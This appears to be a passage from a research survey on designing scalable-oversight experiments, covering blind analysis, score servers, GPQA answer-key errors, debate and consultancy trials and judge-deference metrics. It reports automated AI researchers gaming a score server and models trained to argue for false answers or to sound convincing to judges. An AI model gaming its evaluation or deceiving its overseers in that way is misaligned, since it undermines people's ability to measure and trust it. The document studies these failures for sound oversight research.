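The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what an algorithm reveals. With a budget B, a noise rate σ and n items in the holdout, changing one item can multiply the probability of any sequence of answers by at most e^(2B/σn). For 10,000 items, a noise rate of 0.01 and a budget of 10, this factor is about 1.2, so the answers hardly depend on any single label. With only 200 items, the factor is about 22,000, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 1.2 would require a noise rate of 0.5, enough to hide any real difference between methods. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the algorithm may do better in practice, but it was clearly made for datasets much larger than a panel of experts can grade.

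It also fits oversight experiments awkwardly, because it assumes that the experimenter has a labelled training set to study. A team simulating work without cheap verification shouldn't have one, so someone else would have to hold both sets and run the algorithm.

Having a separate holder of the labels is useful with or without the algorithm. The holder could be a colleague who designs no methods, or a server that accepts predictions and returns a score. It can limit how many scores a team requests and log each request. Most papers don't state the number of attempts, but a reader who learns that a team requested 100 scores before reporting 69% can discount the result accordingly.

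These measures protect the accuracy of the reported score, but they don't stop the experimenter from learning which method works on the task, because the score is meant to show that. A team must finish its choices before it sees any score if the experiment is to test whether it could have managed without labels.

### Freezing the analysis before unblinding

Physicists use a procedure called blind analysis for this. They worry that people look hard for mistakes when a result is surprising and stop looking when it matches their expectations. So they hide the answer from themselves while they decide which data to exclude, which corrections to make and how large the uncertainties are. They then freeze the analysis, uncover the answer and publish what they find.

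The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how a subatomic particle wobbles in a magnetic field, and its result depended on the exact rate of a clock. Two physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock slightly off its nominal rate and kept the true rate secret. The analysts could do all their work and compare results, but couldn't tell whether the final number would agree with theory. In February 2021, after voting that the analysis was ready, the members opened the envelope containing the clock's rate.

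In a different kind of blind test, a small group secretly added a fake signal to data from the gravitational-wave detectors LIGO and Virgo in September 2010. The rest of the collaboration found the signal, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. This resembles the planted flaws that Leike suggested for oversight experiments, but it involved a whole collaboration. It tested the decision to announce a discovery as well as the ability to detect a signal.

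An oversight team could follow the same steps. It would first decide on the protocol, the models, the number of rounds, the rule for ending training, the grounds for excluding a question or participant, and the comparison it planned to report. It could check that its scoring code ran by using labels that the holder had randomly shuffled. The holder would release the real labels only after these steps. If the team later found a mistake, it could correct it but would have to publish both the original and the corrected version.

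However, a given team can use each set of labels for this purpose only once. After ten rounds of Bowman and colleagues' outer loop on the same task, the researchers have seen ten scores, and the tenth is no longer evidence of what they could achieve without that feedback. They can revise as often as they like during development, as long as the result they report comes from a first attempt on a new task.

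### Automated researchers with a score server

AI systems can now be the experimenters, and they can try many more methods than people can. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies had to get a small Qwen model to supervise a larger one in judging which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum.

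Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. At that PGR, the strong model did almost as well as if it had trained on true labels.

The researchers removed the labels from the agents' working environment and set up a remote server that took predictions and returned a PGR. But an agent could request as many scores as it liked, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test set in effect became a validation set, which researchers use for tuning. The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Capping the number of submissions helped only at very tight limits, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The study therefore withheld true labels from the student during training but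 gave the agents running the experiments constant feedback based on those labels.

Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the team deliberately made the task crisp so that it could reliably tell whether the agents were making progress. That was reasonable for a study of whether agents can do research at all, but it means the 0.97 doesn't show what the agents would have achieved on a problem that gave them no score.

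Luck alone can't easily explain the result. The researchers applied the best method to maths and coding datasets that the agents hadn't used in their search, and it reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was twice the human baseline. If the agents had just picked the luckiest of many equal methods, almost all of the advantage should have disappeared. The second-best method got 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. The researchers did allow each method's settings, but nothing else, to be retuned on the new data, so the datasets were not entirely held out.

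The loss on coding illustrates the harm that fresh questions can't repair. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the strong model's ability before training, which was much lower on code than on maths. The method may work well on the right kind of task, but the agents learned that chat preferences were such a task by scoring their attempts. Somebody using the method on unlabelled work would have no way to find out whether it suited the new task.

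Anthropic also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the half-point gain was not statistically significant. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the test may be weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect that their simple way of getting judgements from the model was to blame. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents worked with.

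### A held-out benchmark and behavioural audits

Wen and colleagues recommended that future studies test such methods on entirely held-out datasets. In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of small open models. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve a combined score on three to five public benchmarks. They submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions.

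Chen and colleagues kept two further measures from the agents. The first was another benchmark for each behaviour, which the operating system hid from the agents and their instructions never mentioned. The second was Petri, a tool that audits a model in simulated situations over several turns of conversation. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose the best of the leading methods on the agents' leaderboard, so they call it a validation set. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. They also report that the leaderboard's top method, taken without this selection, beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours.

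In the Petri audits, the chosen methods made models safer in almost every comparison. This is better evidence than the April study's headline figure, because neither the agents nor the researchers had used the audit to pick a winner. The hidden measures could also detect failures, such as gains that didn't generalise when agents had only one benchmark to improve. In a side experiment, the researchers made agents accept only novel methods for reducing flattery and power-seeking. These methods matched or beat the usual ones on the agents' own score, but in the audit the one for flattery did worse and the one for power-seeking did much better.

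Each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method before training began, and the system froze the text before any results came in. As in blind analysis, this prevents an agent from inventing a reason for a result afterwards. But the agent had already seen the scores of all earlier methods, its own and other agents', when it wrote the paper, so the freeze doesn't prevent it from using those scores to search for a method that scores well.

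Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which the researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scores for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum biases this figure upwards, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

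In another part of the study, the agents worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve its score on the Petri audit itself. After trying about 50 solutions, they had closed 65% of the safety gap on that audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That may be real progress, but Petri was no longer the independent test it had been for the smaller models.

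## Do expert-written questions from outside the judges' field remove cheap checking?

Hiding the answer key from judges achieves little if they can look the answers up. Someone with a textbook and an hour could probably have worked out many of the exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to give oversight researchers questions on which searching helps very little.

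### Writers, specialists and outsiders

A specialist with a PhD, or studying for one, wrote each question, with four options and an explanation of the answer. A second specialist in the same field tried the question and commented on it, and the writer could revise it before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted web access.

The specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average, and part of everyone's pay depended on results. Writers earned bonuses when other specialists answered correctly and when outsiders didn't. If writers had earned only the second bonus, they could have profited from questions that were ambiguous or wrong. Outsiders earned large bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to keep searching rather than guess.

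In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, and the outsiders chose it 34% of the time after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question. The expertise gap, the difference in accuracy between the people who can score the task and an unassisted judge, was 31 percentage points. In about a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the writer, the specialist later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreements raises the specialists' figure to 74% and the gap to 40 points. Random guessing would get 25%, so if the outsiders either knew an answer or guessed, they knew only about one in eight.

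These figures cover all the questions that Rein and colleagues collected, including some they later filtered out. Most people now use a smaller set, GPQA Diamond, which keeps 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Selecting questions this way makes the outsiders look worse than they are. Suppose each of three outsiders has a 34% chance of answering each question correctly. If researchers keep only the questions that at least two of them got wrong, the recorded accuracy falls to about 20%, but a fourth outsider would still get 34% of those questions right. A team that uses Diamond therefore has to measure the gap between specialists and outsiders again with new people.

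### What the judge still gets for free

GPQA puts a judge in much the same position as a patient reading a model's medical advice. The judge can follow the words of an explanation but can't find out whether it is right by reading about the subject for half an hour. The outsiders were able, well motivated and free to search, so a protocol that raises such people's accuracy far above 34% must be giving them something they couldn't easily find themselves.

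The format still helps judges. They know that exactly one of four options is correct, so they can eliminate options and look for contradictions, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did. The answer is also short, and everybody agrees on what would make it right. In Bowkis and colleagues' terms, GPQA consists of crisp tasks for which the judge lacks the knowledge. It doesn't test whether a protocol can handle work on which specialists disagree.

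Adding more judges wouldn't correct errors that the outsiders share. GPQA's wrong options are meant to look plausible to non-experts, so outsiders probably favour the same wrong option on many questions, but their average accuracy can't show how many.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection built for oversight research, removes some of the help. For 191 of the Diamond questions, it adds a worked solution that specialists have checked step by step and a flawed solution that leads to a wrong answer. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and the specialists then tried to make the errors subtle enough to deceive someone with little scientific training. A judge can now be given a page of argument and asked to find the bad step, which is closer to reviewing real work. But the flaws are planted, and as Leike noted, it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

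### When the model overtakes the specialists

When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, a little above the outsiders and well below the specialists, as sandwiching requires. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on GPQA Diamond of 96.0% for the company's flagship model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other recent models. Vals AI, which runs its own evaluations, found similar scores and no longer tests new models on the set.

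An outsider who copies the model's answers would now agree with the key about 96% of the time, differing on only about eight of the 198 questions. A protocol that helped judges catch half of these would raise their score by two points, and the standard error of a score in this range is about 1.4 points. So it would be hard to distinguish a good protocol from a useless one in an experiment on a current model's natural mistakes.

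Researchers can still use the questions with an older model that scores between the outsiders and the specialists, although its mistakes and persuasiveness may differ from those of current models. Or they can tell a current model to defend a wrong answer, as in debate. This gives the judge plenty of errors to catch, however able the model is, as long as the answer key is right and the judge doesn't know the subject. But the judge then faces deliberate sabotage, which has the same drawback here as when models play the non-experts.

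The outsiders' 34% may also no longer hold, because they searched the web in 2023, and a search today can return an answer written by a model that scores above 90% on these questions. An experimenter who wants a baseline without help from a model now has to block such answers.

### Errors in the key

As models improve, errors in the answer key are likely to cause a growing share of their disagreements with it. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly, it disagrees with the key on 190 of them and on all 50 with a wrong key, so key errors account for 21% of the disagreements. If it answers 95% of the 950 correctly, it disagrees on about 48 of them and on the same 50, so key errors account for just over half.

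For GPQA Diamond, the number of doubtful questions is close to the number that the best model gets "wrong". The specialists who worked on *FindTheFlaws* disagreed with the original writers on seven of the 198 questions and marked them unreliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of many models' answers to look for suspicious answer keys, and flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions it analysed. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models tended to agree on an option that the key marks as wrong. The key may be mistaken, or the strong models may have chosen a convincing wrong option. The paper doesn't settle which, because non-experts can't reliably judge the questions, which is also why GPQA is useful for oversight research. Its main results count all the GPQA keys as correct.

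Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert-written questions from many fields, seems to have a much larger problem with its answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the set, reports that expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers, even after its makers had removed or revised doubtful questions. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, and it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific literature research, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Wrong answers may therefore explain part of why the highest score in OpenAI's table is only 65.0%.

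A reviewer who disagrees with an answer may be wrong, since they may not know the old paper that settles the question. But the way the set was built probably raised its share of errors. AI World, in a story on FutureHouse's audit, explains that the makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes checking each explanation. In the example above, keeping only the questions that the weaker model failed raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. GPQA Diamond's selection works in the opposite direction, because it keeps only questions on which other specialists could reach the writer's answer.

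The most detailed audit so far is *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), led by Yale physicists and computer scientists. It examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. A physicist from the relevant subfield reviewed each question. The reviewers attributed the failure to the question or its answer key in 86 cases, to the grading in four, and to the model in eight. Removing the 86 faulty questions raised the model's average score from 47% on 202 questions to 79% on 116.

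The higher score comes entirely from the smaller number of questions, since the average number of accepted answers fell slightly, from about 96 to 91. The physicists also examined only questions on which the model and the key disagreed, so they would have missed any where the model matched a wrong key, which can happen when the writer's mistake is a common one. This is the same one-sided exclusion as dropping questions after seeing that a favoured protocol failed on them. And since the physicists read the model's responses as well as the key, a persuasive derivation may have swayed some of them. Still, they would have to be wrong about most of the 86 for the original score to be fair.

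*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts such faults into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading problems. Ansari and colleagues found a question in another physics set that asked for an energy without specifying a convention, so two reasonable readings gave answers that differed by a factor of four. *Fantastic Bugs* describes answer keys that treat constant-rate depreciation as linear when it is exponential. In a third physics set, an automatic grader gave zero credit to a correct formula because the key used another algebraic form. Multiple choice largely avoids this grading problem, so replacing it with free answers to make the judge's job more realistic also makes the grading less reliable.

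Wrong answer keys are especially harmful in an oversight experiment because they can make a protocol's success count as a failure. If a debate question has a wrong key, the experimenter unknowingly tells the "honest" debater to defend a false answer. A judge who recognises that it is false chooses the true answer, and the experimenter records that the dishonest debater fooled the judge. Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model to score higher on flawed questions may likewise reinforce wrong answers.

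A team can reduce the damage by having new specialists check a random sample of questions before the experiment starts, including some on which the model agrees with the answer key. The sample gives a rough limit on the accuracy any protocol can show, and the specialists can reject questions without knowing which protocol would benefit.

### Fuzzy tasks that only specialists find easy

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and argues that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one familiar feature. They can include images, set longer tasks, accept outputs that are hard to grade, or aim beyond what human experts can do. The last option is awkward for a testbed that relies on experts for its final scores, because if no expert can do the task, the experimenter needs another source of truth.

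Bowkis and colleagues propose giving up easy grading and using "relative" hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which a specialist can supervise easily but a non-expert can't. For example, an experienced statistician may quickly see that a clinical trial plan is poor, even though no short list of rules defines a good plan. A historian reading the same plan might find it thorough. Experimenters use the specialist's verdict as the gold label and measure how much each oversight protocol improves the historian's judgement.

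This design is close to Cotra's original idea of sandwiching, and it includes what GPQA leaves out. The historian has no list of options, and may be misled in a consistent way by careful formatting or a large sample size. The design depends on specialists agreeing about fuzzy work, which an experimenter would have to check for each task.

Bowkis and colleagues want to use such tasks to study a weakness they see in existing protocols. Debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier ones, but the answers may share a hidden flaw. For example, five analyses of a drug can look like strong evidence to a judge who doesn't know that they all rest on one badly measured outcome. Researchers could give non-experts tasks with a shared flaw that a specialist knows about, and see which protocol leads the non-experts to discount the evidence.

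Success in this test would still leave some doubt about whether a protocol would work on a very advanced system. The historian may do badly only because they lack facts that any statistics textbook contains, and a protocol can fix that by having the model explain them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a very advanced system might rely on concepts no human has, which no textbook would cover. The design also becomes outdated in the same way as GPQA, since it stops being a sandwich once models supervise clinical trials better than statisticians do. But a specialist can judge newly written plans, so researchers don't depend on a fixed list of questions whose answers may end up in training data.

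### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one specialist. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have a heart condition without knowing what is wrong. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026), Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Suppose each question has four possible answers, each from a different medical field. For every question, the experimenter picks one of the four fields at random and asks a specialist in it whether the correct answer lies in their field. Over 400 questions, about 100 responses will be yes, which gives an ordinary label. The other 300 or so will be no, which only rules out one wrong answer per question.

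If the model is right about a question, it never chooses the ruled-out answer. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong answers, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them, so it gets caught a third of the time. The model's error rate is therefore about three times the rate at which it gets caught. If it chose the ruled-out answer on 30 of the 300 questions, or 10%, its error rate is about 30% and its accuracy about 70%. In general, with K options and a share q of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer:

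accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

In the example this is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Because the experimenter picks the specialist at random, the estimate is unbiased even if the model favours one wrong answer. If a hospital instead sent each case to the most likely department, the specialists would mostly rule out the tempting wrong answers, so they would catch the model's errors more often and the formula would understate its accuracy.

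Ruling out an answer gives less information than confirming one, so the estimate is noisier. In the example, its standard error is about 5 points, compared with 2.6 for 300 ordinary labels. The experimenter would need almost four times as many rule-outs to match that precision. The number needed rises steeply with more options and a weaker model. In one of the study's tasks, the model had to identify which of 16 industries a financial report came from, and it was right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, it takes about 71 rule-outs to replace one ordinary label. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two kinds of label and giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

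The researchers tested the method on several sets of questions, including GPQA. They estimated the accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as 59.2% from 120 rule-outs and 64.2% from 120 ordinary labels. Its accuracy on the whole set was 59.5%. The rule-out estimate was closer partly by luck, since its standard error was about twice as large. The researchers also used rule-outs to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on all three test sets. They report the better of two ways of scoring the candidates, which may make this result look slightly better than it is.

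But no specialists took part. The researchers generated the rule-outs from existing answer keys, so every "specialist" was infallible. The four options in a GPQA question also don't belong to four different professions. The experiments confirm that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but real specialists may be wrong about their own fields, and those fields may overlap. If five of the 100 specialists who should have said yes said no instead, the estimate in the example would fall from 70% to about 67%.

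The method is useful for a testbed because nobody needs to know the full answer, so the final scores can cover questions that no single expert could grade. But it only estimates a model's average accuracy. A judge deciding whether to trust a particular diagnosis learns only that a specialist has excluded one alternative. The method also needs a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open-ended problems into lists, for instance by asking each engineering team whether a software fault lies in its component, but they acknowledge that other open-ended work may not divide this way.

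## How can one tell that the judges really cannot check?

Judges who know nothing about a subject may still have a quick way to tell good answers from bad ones. For example, they can paste medical advice into another chatbot, or search a document for the words a claim quotes from it. If experimenters miss a shortcut like this, they will credit the oversight protocol with accuracy that the judges would have had anyway.

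The outsiders who tried GPQA's questions provided a baseline for the questions alone. But an oversight experiment also shows judges a model's writing, and its style can give the answer away. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, an account of an abandoned project at New York University, reports that prompting honest and dishonest models differently always led to large differences in style or formatting. A judge could have used these to tell the models apart without understanding the subject. The team switched to identical prompts.

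Four controls help to show whether judges have a shortcut:

| Control | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Judges answer with no help | What they already know |
| Judges use every permitted tool except the model | What they could find out without the protocol |
| A model argues for a wrong answer | Whether a false argument can fool them |
| Logs of searches, pages and conversations | How they reached a verdict, and whether they kept to the rules |

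If the task is as hard as intended, judges should do badly in the first two conditions, and the model in the third should often fool them. A team could also show judges the arguments without the question, since judges who still pick the honest side are probably relying on style.

### Missing information and missing skill

In most early debate experiments, the debaters could read a short story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Experimenters can control this information gap exactly, and can close it by letting the judge read the story. But the judge can understand any passage they see, so one genuine quotation may settle the question.

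A judge may instead lack skill, like a patient who can read every number in their blood test results without knowing what the numbers mean together. This gap is closer to the situation that worries oversight researchers, but it is harder to be sure of, because people's skills vary and they may be able to look up part of what they lack. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) add a third kind of gap, in tools, by giving a calculator to the models but not to the judge.

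### Non-programmers judging code

The NYU team wanted a large gap in skill, so it hired five people who couldn't program. It showed them a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked them which output the function would return. They could see all the relevant code and search the web.

In some sessions two models debated. In others, known as consultancy, a single model argued for one of the two answers, chosen at random, and the judge could question it. The team used consultancy partly to test the experiment itself. If a consultant arguing for the wrong answer rarely fools the judges, the models aren't exploiting the gap in skill, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether debate would help.

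The first pilot used fairly easy problems from the HumanEval set, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model. The second used harder problems from the APPS set, with Claude 3 Opus. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in 80% of the debates in both pilots, and in 100% of the consultancies in the first pilot and 90% in the second. The average confidence figures imply that only seven of the 20 consultants were dishonest, and that the judges caught all seven. With so few cases, the true rate at which judges catch dishonest consultants could be as low as about 65%, but the team considered the results sufficient reason to drop the design.

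The judges' explanations show that they managed it with methods that required no training in programming. One worked through the computation step by step. Another noticed that a debater had started to agree with its opponent. A third had to decide how many sentences in "Hello world" begin with the word "I", and didn't believe the consultant, who defended the answer 1 by appealing to the function's "metaphorical" and "abstract" logic.

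The search logs were also discouraging. Judges averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 searches and less than one page visit per session. Some searched only for the name of a variable, not realising that programmers choose such names freely. According to the post, a skilled liar could invent a false but consistent account of how the programming language works, which only an outside source could expose. So in a valid experiment, many verdicts should depend on a specific search.

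The author mainly blames the models. GPT-4 Turbo kept its arguments vague even when the team prompted it to discuss particular lines of code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. The team removed the hints and gave the dishonest model a doctored record of the code running, but this made little difference. On harder questions, the honest models also made too many mistakes. The author doesn't see these results as evidence against debate, and suggests training models specifically to argue well for false answers.

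The answer key may also have been wrong. Both debate verdicts marked wrong in the first pilot concerned the same function, which looks like a routine for writing a number in another base. The normal routine would turn 8 into 22 in base 3, but the function in the post subtracts where the normal one divides, so it returns 222. If the answer key came from a test written for the normal routine, the judges may have been right. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later project, abandoned APPS because too many of its labels were wrong.

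### Deferring to a model that is usually right

A judge who always agrees with a consultant assigned a random side is right half the time. In practice, though, a model usually argues for its own answer, which is often correct, so judges can score well just by deferring.

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the gain in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment. They reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

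Participants alone and the model asked directly had both scored 57.2% on these four-option questions. If participants either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 43% of the answers. Using this strategy to answer those themselves and copy the model on the other 57% would give a score of roughly 43 + 57 × 0.572, or 76%, which is close to the 75.4% they actually scored.

The close match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse on the questions people didn't know. Long conversations may also reflect hard questions rather than cause wrong answers. But the calculation shows that people can gain almost 20 points without detecting any errors. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people using the same strategy would score about 97% and still miss every error on unfamiliar questions.

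The researchers therefore ran a preliminary experiment on subjects that participants were unlikely to know. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and participants scored 55% alone. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. After questioning the model freely, participants reached 71%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its original answers. Half of them first read its arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong.

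Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had missed, but not all of these show successful oversight. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* sorts the 72 conversations by what happened. In 20, the model changed its mind and argued for the correct answer. Four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six learned nothing useful. One consulted an outside source against the rules, and another already knew the answer. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the model's errors, the participant found a contradiction or pieced the answer together from the model's replies.

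### Twenty minutes of research

For the main study, the researchers recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The topics were similar, except that surgery replaced general medicine. For each topic, an expert wrote the questions or helped modify them so that nobody could find an answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

Participants first stated their confidence in each option. They then read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, knowing only that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave their confidence again. Next they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding chatbots, and gave a final verdict. Half also had six questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer.

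GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 73% with the suggested questions and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Before participants saw the model's answer, their confidence averaged close to even odds. The researchers also had ten people search the web without seeing the model's answer, and this group scored 73%. The judges could therefore do a good deal of checking with the permitted tools. A team with only the first baseline would miss this and might conclude that a model's answer, followed by some research, adds about 20 points of accuracy. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, but two of them scored 90% and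 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

The scores of these ten people, who worked without the model, also had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 and 6 points in the two main groups, who saw the model's answers. If everybody copied the same model, they would all get the same score, so the narrower spread in the main groups may be a sign of deference to the model.

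Participants became more confident in the model's wrong answers after reading them, and their confidence rose again after they researched them. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Others treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the model. The pattern remained in the second wave of the study, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer.

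Some of this is reasonable, because a judge should become a little more confident if a model is usually right and a search turns up nothing against its answer. But contrary evidence should turn up more often when the answer is wrong, so a judge who weighed all the evidence properly would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers, at least on the log-odds scale the researchers used. Participants' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which shows that they gave too much weight to what they found. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Misleading web pages might also explain part of it.

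The study can't show how much the participants' trust in the model mattered, because everyone read the same description of it. Researchers could measure this in a testbed by telling some judges that the model is usually right and others that it is often wrong, then showing both groups the same answers.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

In the second NYU pilot, one judge accepted a consultant's answer because the consultant gave the same evidence, a list of values the program had supposedly calculated, however the judge phrased the question. The answer was right, but one value in the list was wrong (the code produces 4 where the consultant claimed infinity). The verdict counted as correct, although the judge had accepted a false argument.

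Suppose a judge rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but finds the real mistake in only 50, and rejects the other 30 because they sound evasive. If developers then train a model against this judge, the model may learn to make flawed solutions like those 30 sound less evasive, so that the judge accepts them. The developers couldn't predict this from the 80% score alone. *FindTheFlaws* therefore argues that experiments should record whether a judge found the true flaw as well as whether the verdict was right.

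Many of the flawed solutions in its datasets come with an expert's note on where or why the reasoning fails, and a judge gets one score for its verdict and another for identifying the flaw. On solutions to GPQA questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

The hardest test uses about 300 arguments about whether particular computer programs work. Each argument reaches the right conclusion but gives a faulty reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts in 26%. On a broader set of flawed arguments, the model identified 77% of the faults and the experts 60%. Both people and models seem to check the reasoning less carefully once they accept the conclusion.

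The figures may also be low because experts disagree about what is wrong with an argument. A judge counted as correct only if another language model decided that its answer matched one expert's description. Designers who use this measure in a testbed should collect descriptions from several experts, or plant the flaws in known locations.

### What honesty earns

Accuracy also doesn't show whether judges accept too much or reject too much. If 80 of 100 outputs are correct, a judge who approves everything is 80% accurate and catches no errors. *When does debate help a weak judge?* notes that hearing a single consultant makes judges more likely to agree with that consultant, so it reports macro-F1, which gives verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" equal weight. The judge who approves everything would score only 0.44 out of 1 on this measure.

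Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues go further and ask how much a protocol rewards a model for telling the truth. They have a model argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. In each run, they record how much probability the judge ends up giving to the answer the model defended. The agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a truthful model, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing a lying one, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to one. An ASD of zero means a lying model scores as well as a truthful one, and a negative ASD means it scores better.

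The ASD and judge accuracy can rank protocols in opposite orders. Take two invented protocols, and suppose that the judge sides with the model as often as these probabilities suggest:

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge believes a truthful model | 80% | 70% |
| Judge believes a lying model | 60% | 20% |
| Accuracy if the model is truthful 95% of the time | 78% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy if the model is truthful 50% of the time | 60% | 75% |
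| ASD | 0.29 | 1.25 |

A looks better with a mostly honest model, but a model that learns from the judge's reactions has much more reason to stay honest under B. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give an extreme case in which the judge believes whatever the model chooses to argue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate on them. The ASD would still be zero, because the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

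They tried the measure on 100 of these maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a version based on squared errors that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, and a judge working alone scored 1.24. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model, scored only about 0.3, so on this measure it was worse than giving the judge no help. Elasky and Nakasako, who also paired weaker judges with stronger debaters, found no meaningful gain in judge accuracy from debate over consultancy.

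If the unaided judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to one, its score of 1.24 means that it gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%. The debate scores correspond to about 85%. So the judge could do most of the checking without help, and the experiment provides little evidence about judges who can't.

The ASD also depends on how well the models lie when told to. In the first NYU pilot, judges put an average of 84% on the correct answer when the consultant was honest and 80% when it was dishonest, leaving 20% for the wrong one. That gives an ASD of roughly 1.4 on the logarithmic scale, higher than Protocol B's. But consultancy scored so well because the dishonest consultants were unconvincing, so the author considered the experiment invalid.

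## Who gives the final score when there is no answer key, and what must be hidden from them?

On a fuzzy task, the final scorer is usually a specialist, such as a statistician who grades clinical trial plans after historians have judged them. The historians' accuracy is measured by how often they agree with the statistician. If the statistician is careless, biased or knows too much about the experiment, the measured accuracy will be wrong, even if the rest of the experiment is well designed.

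### What the scorer shouldn't see

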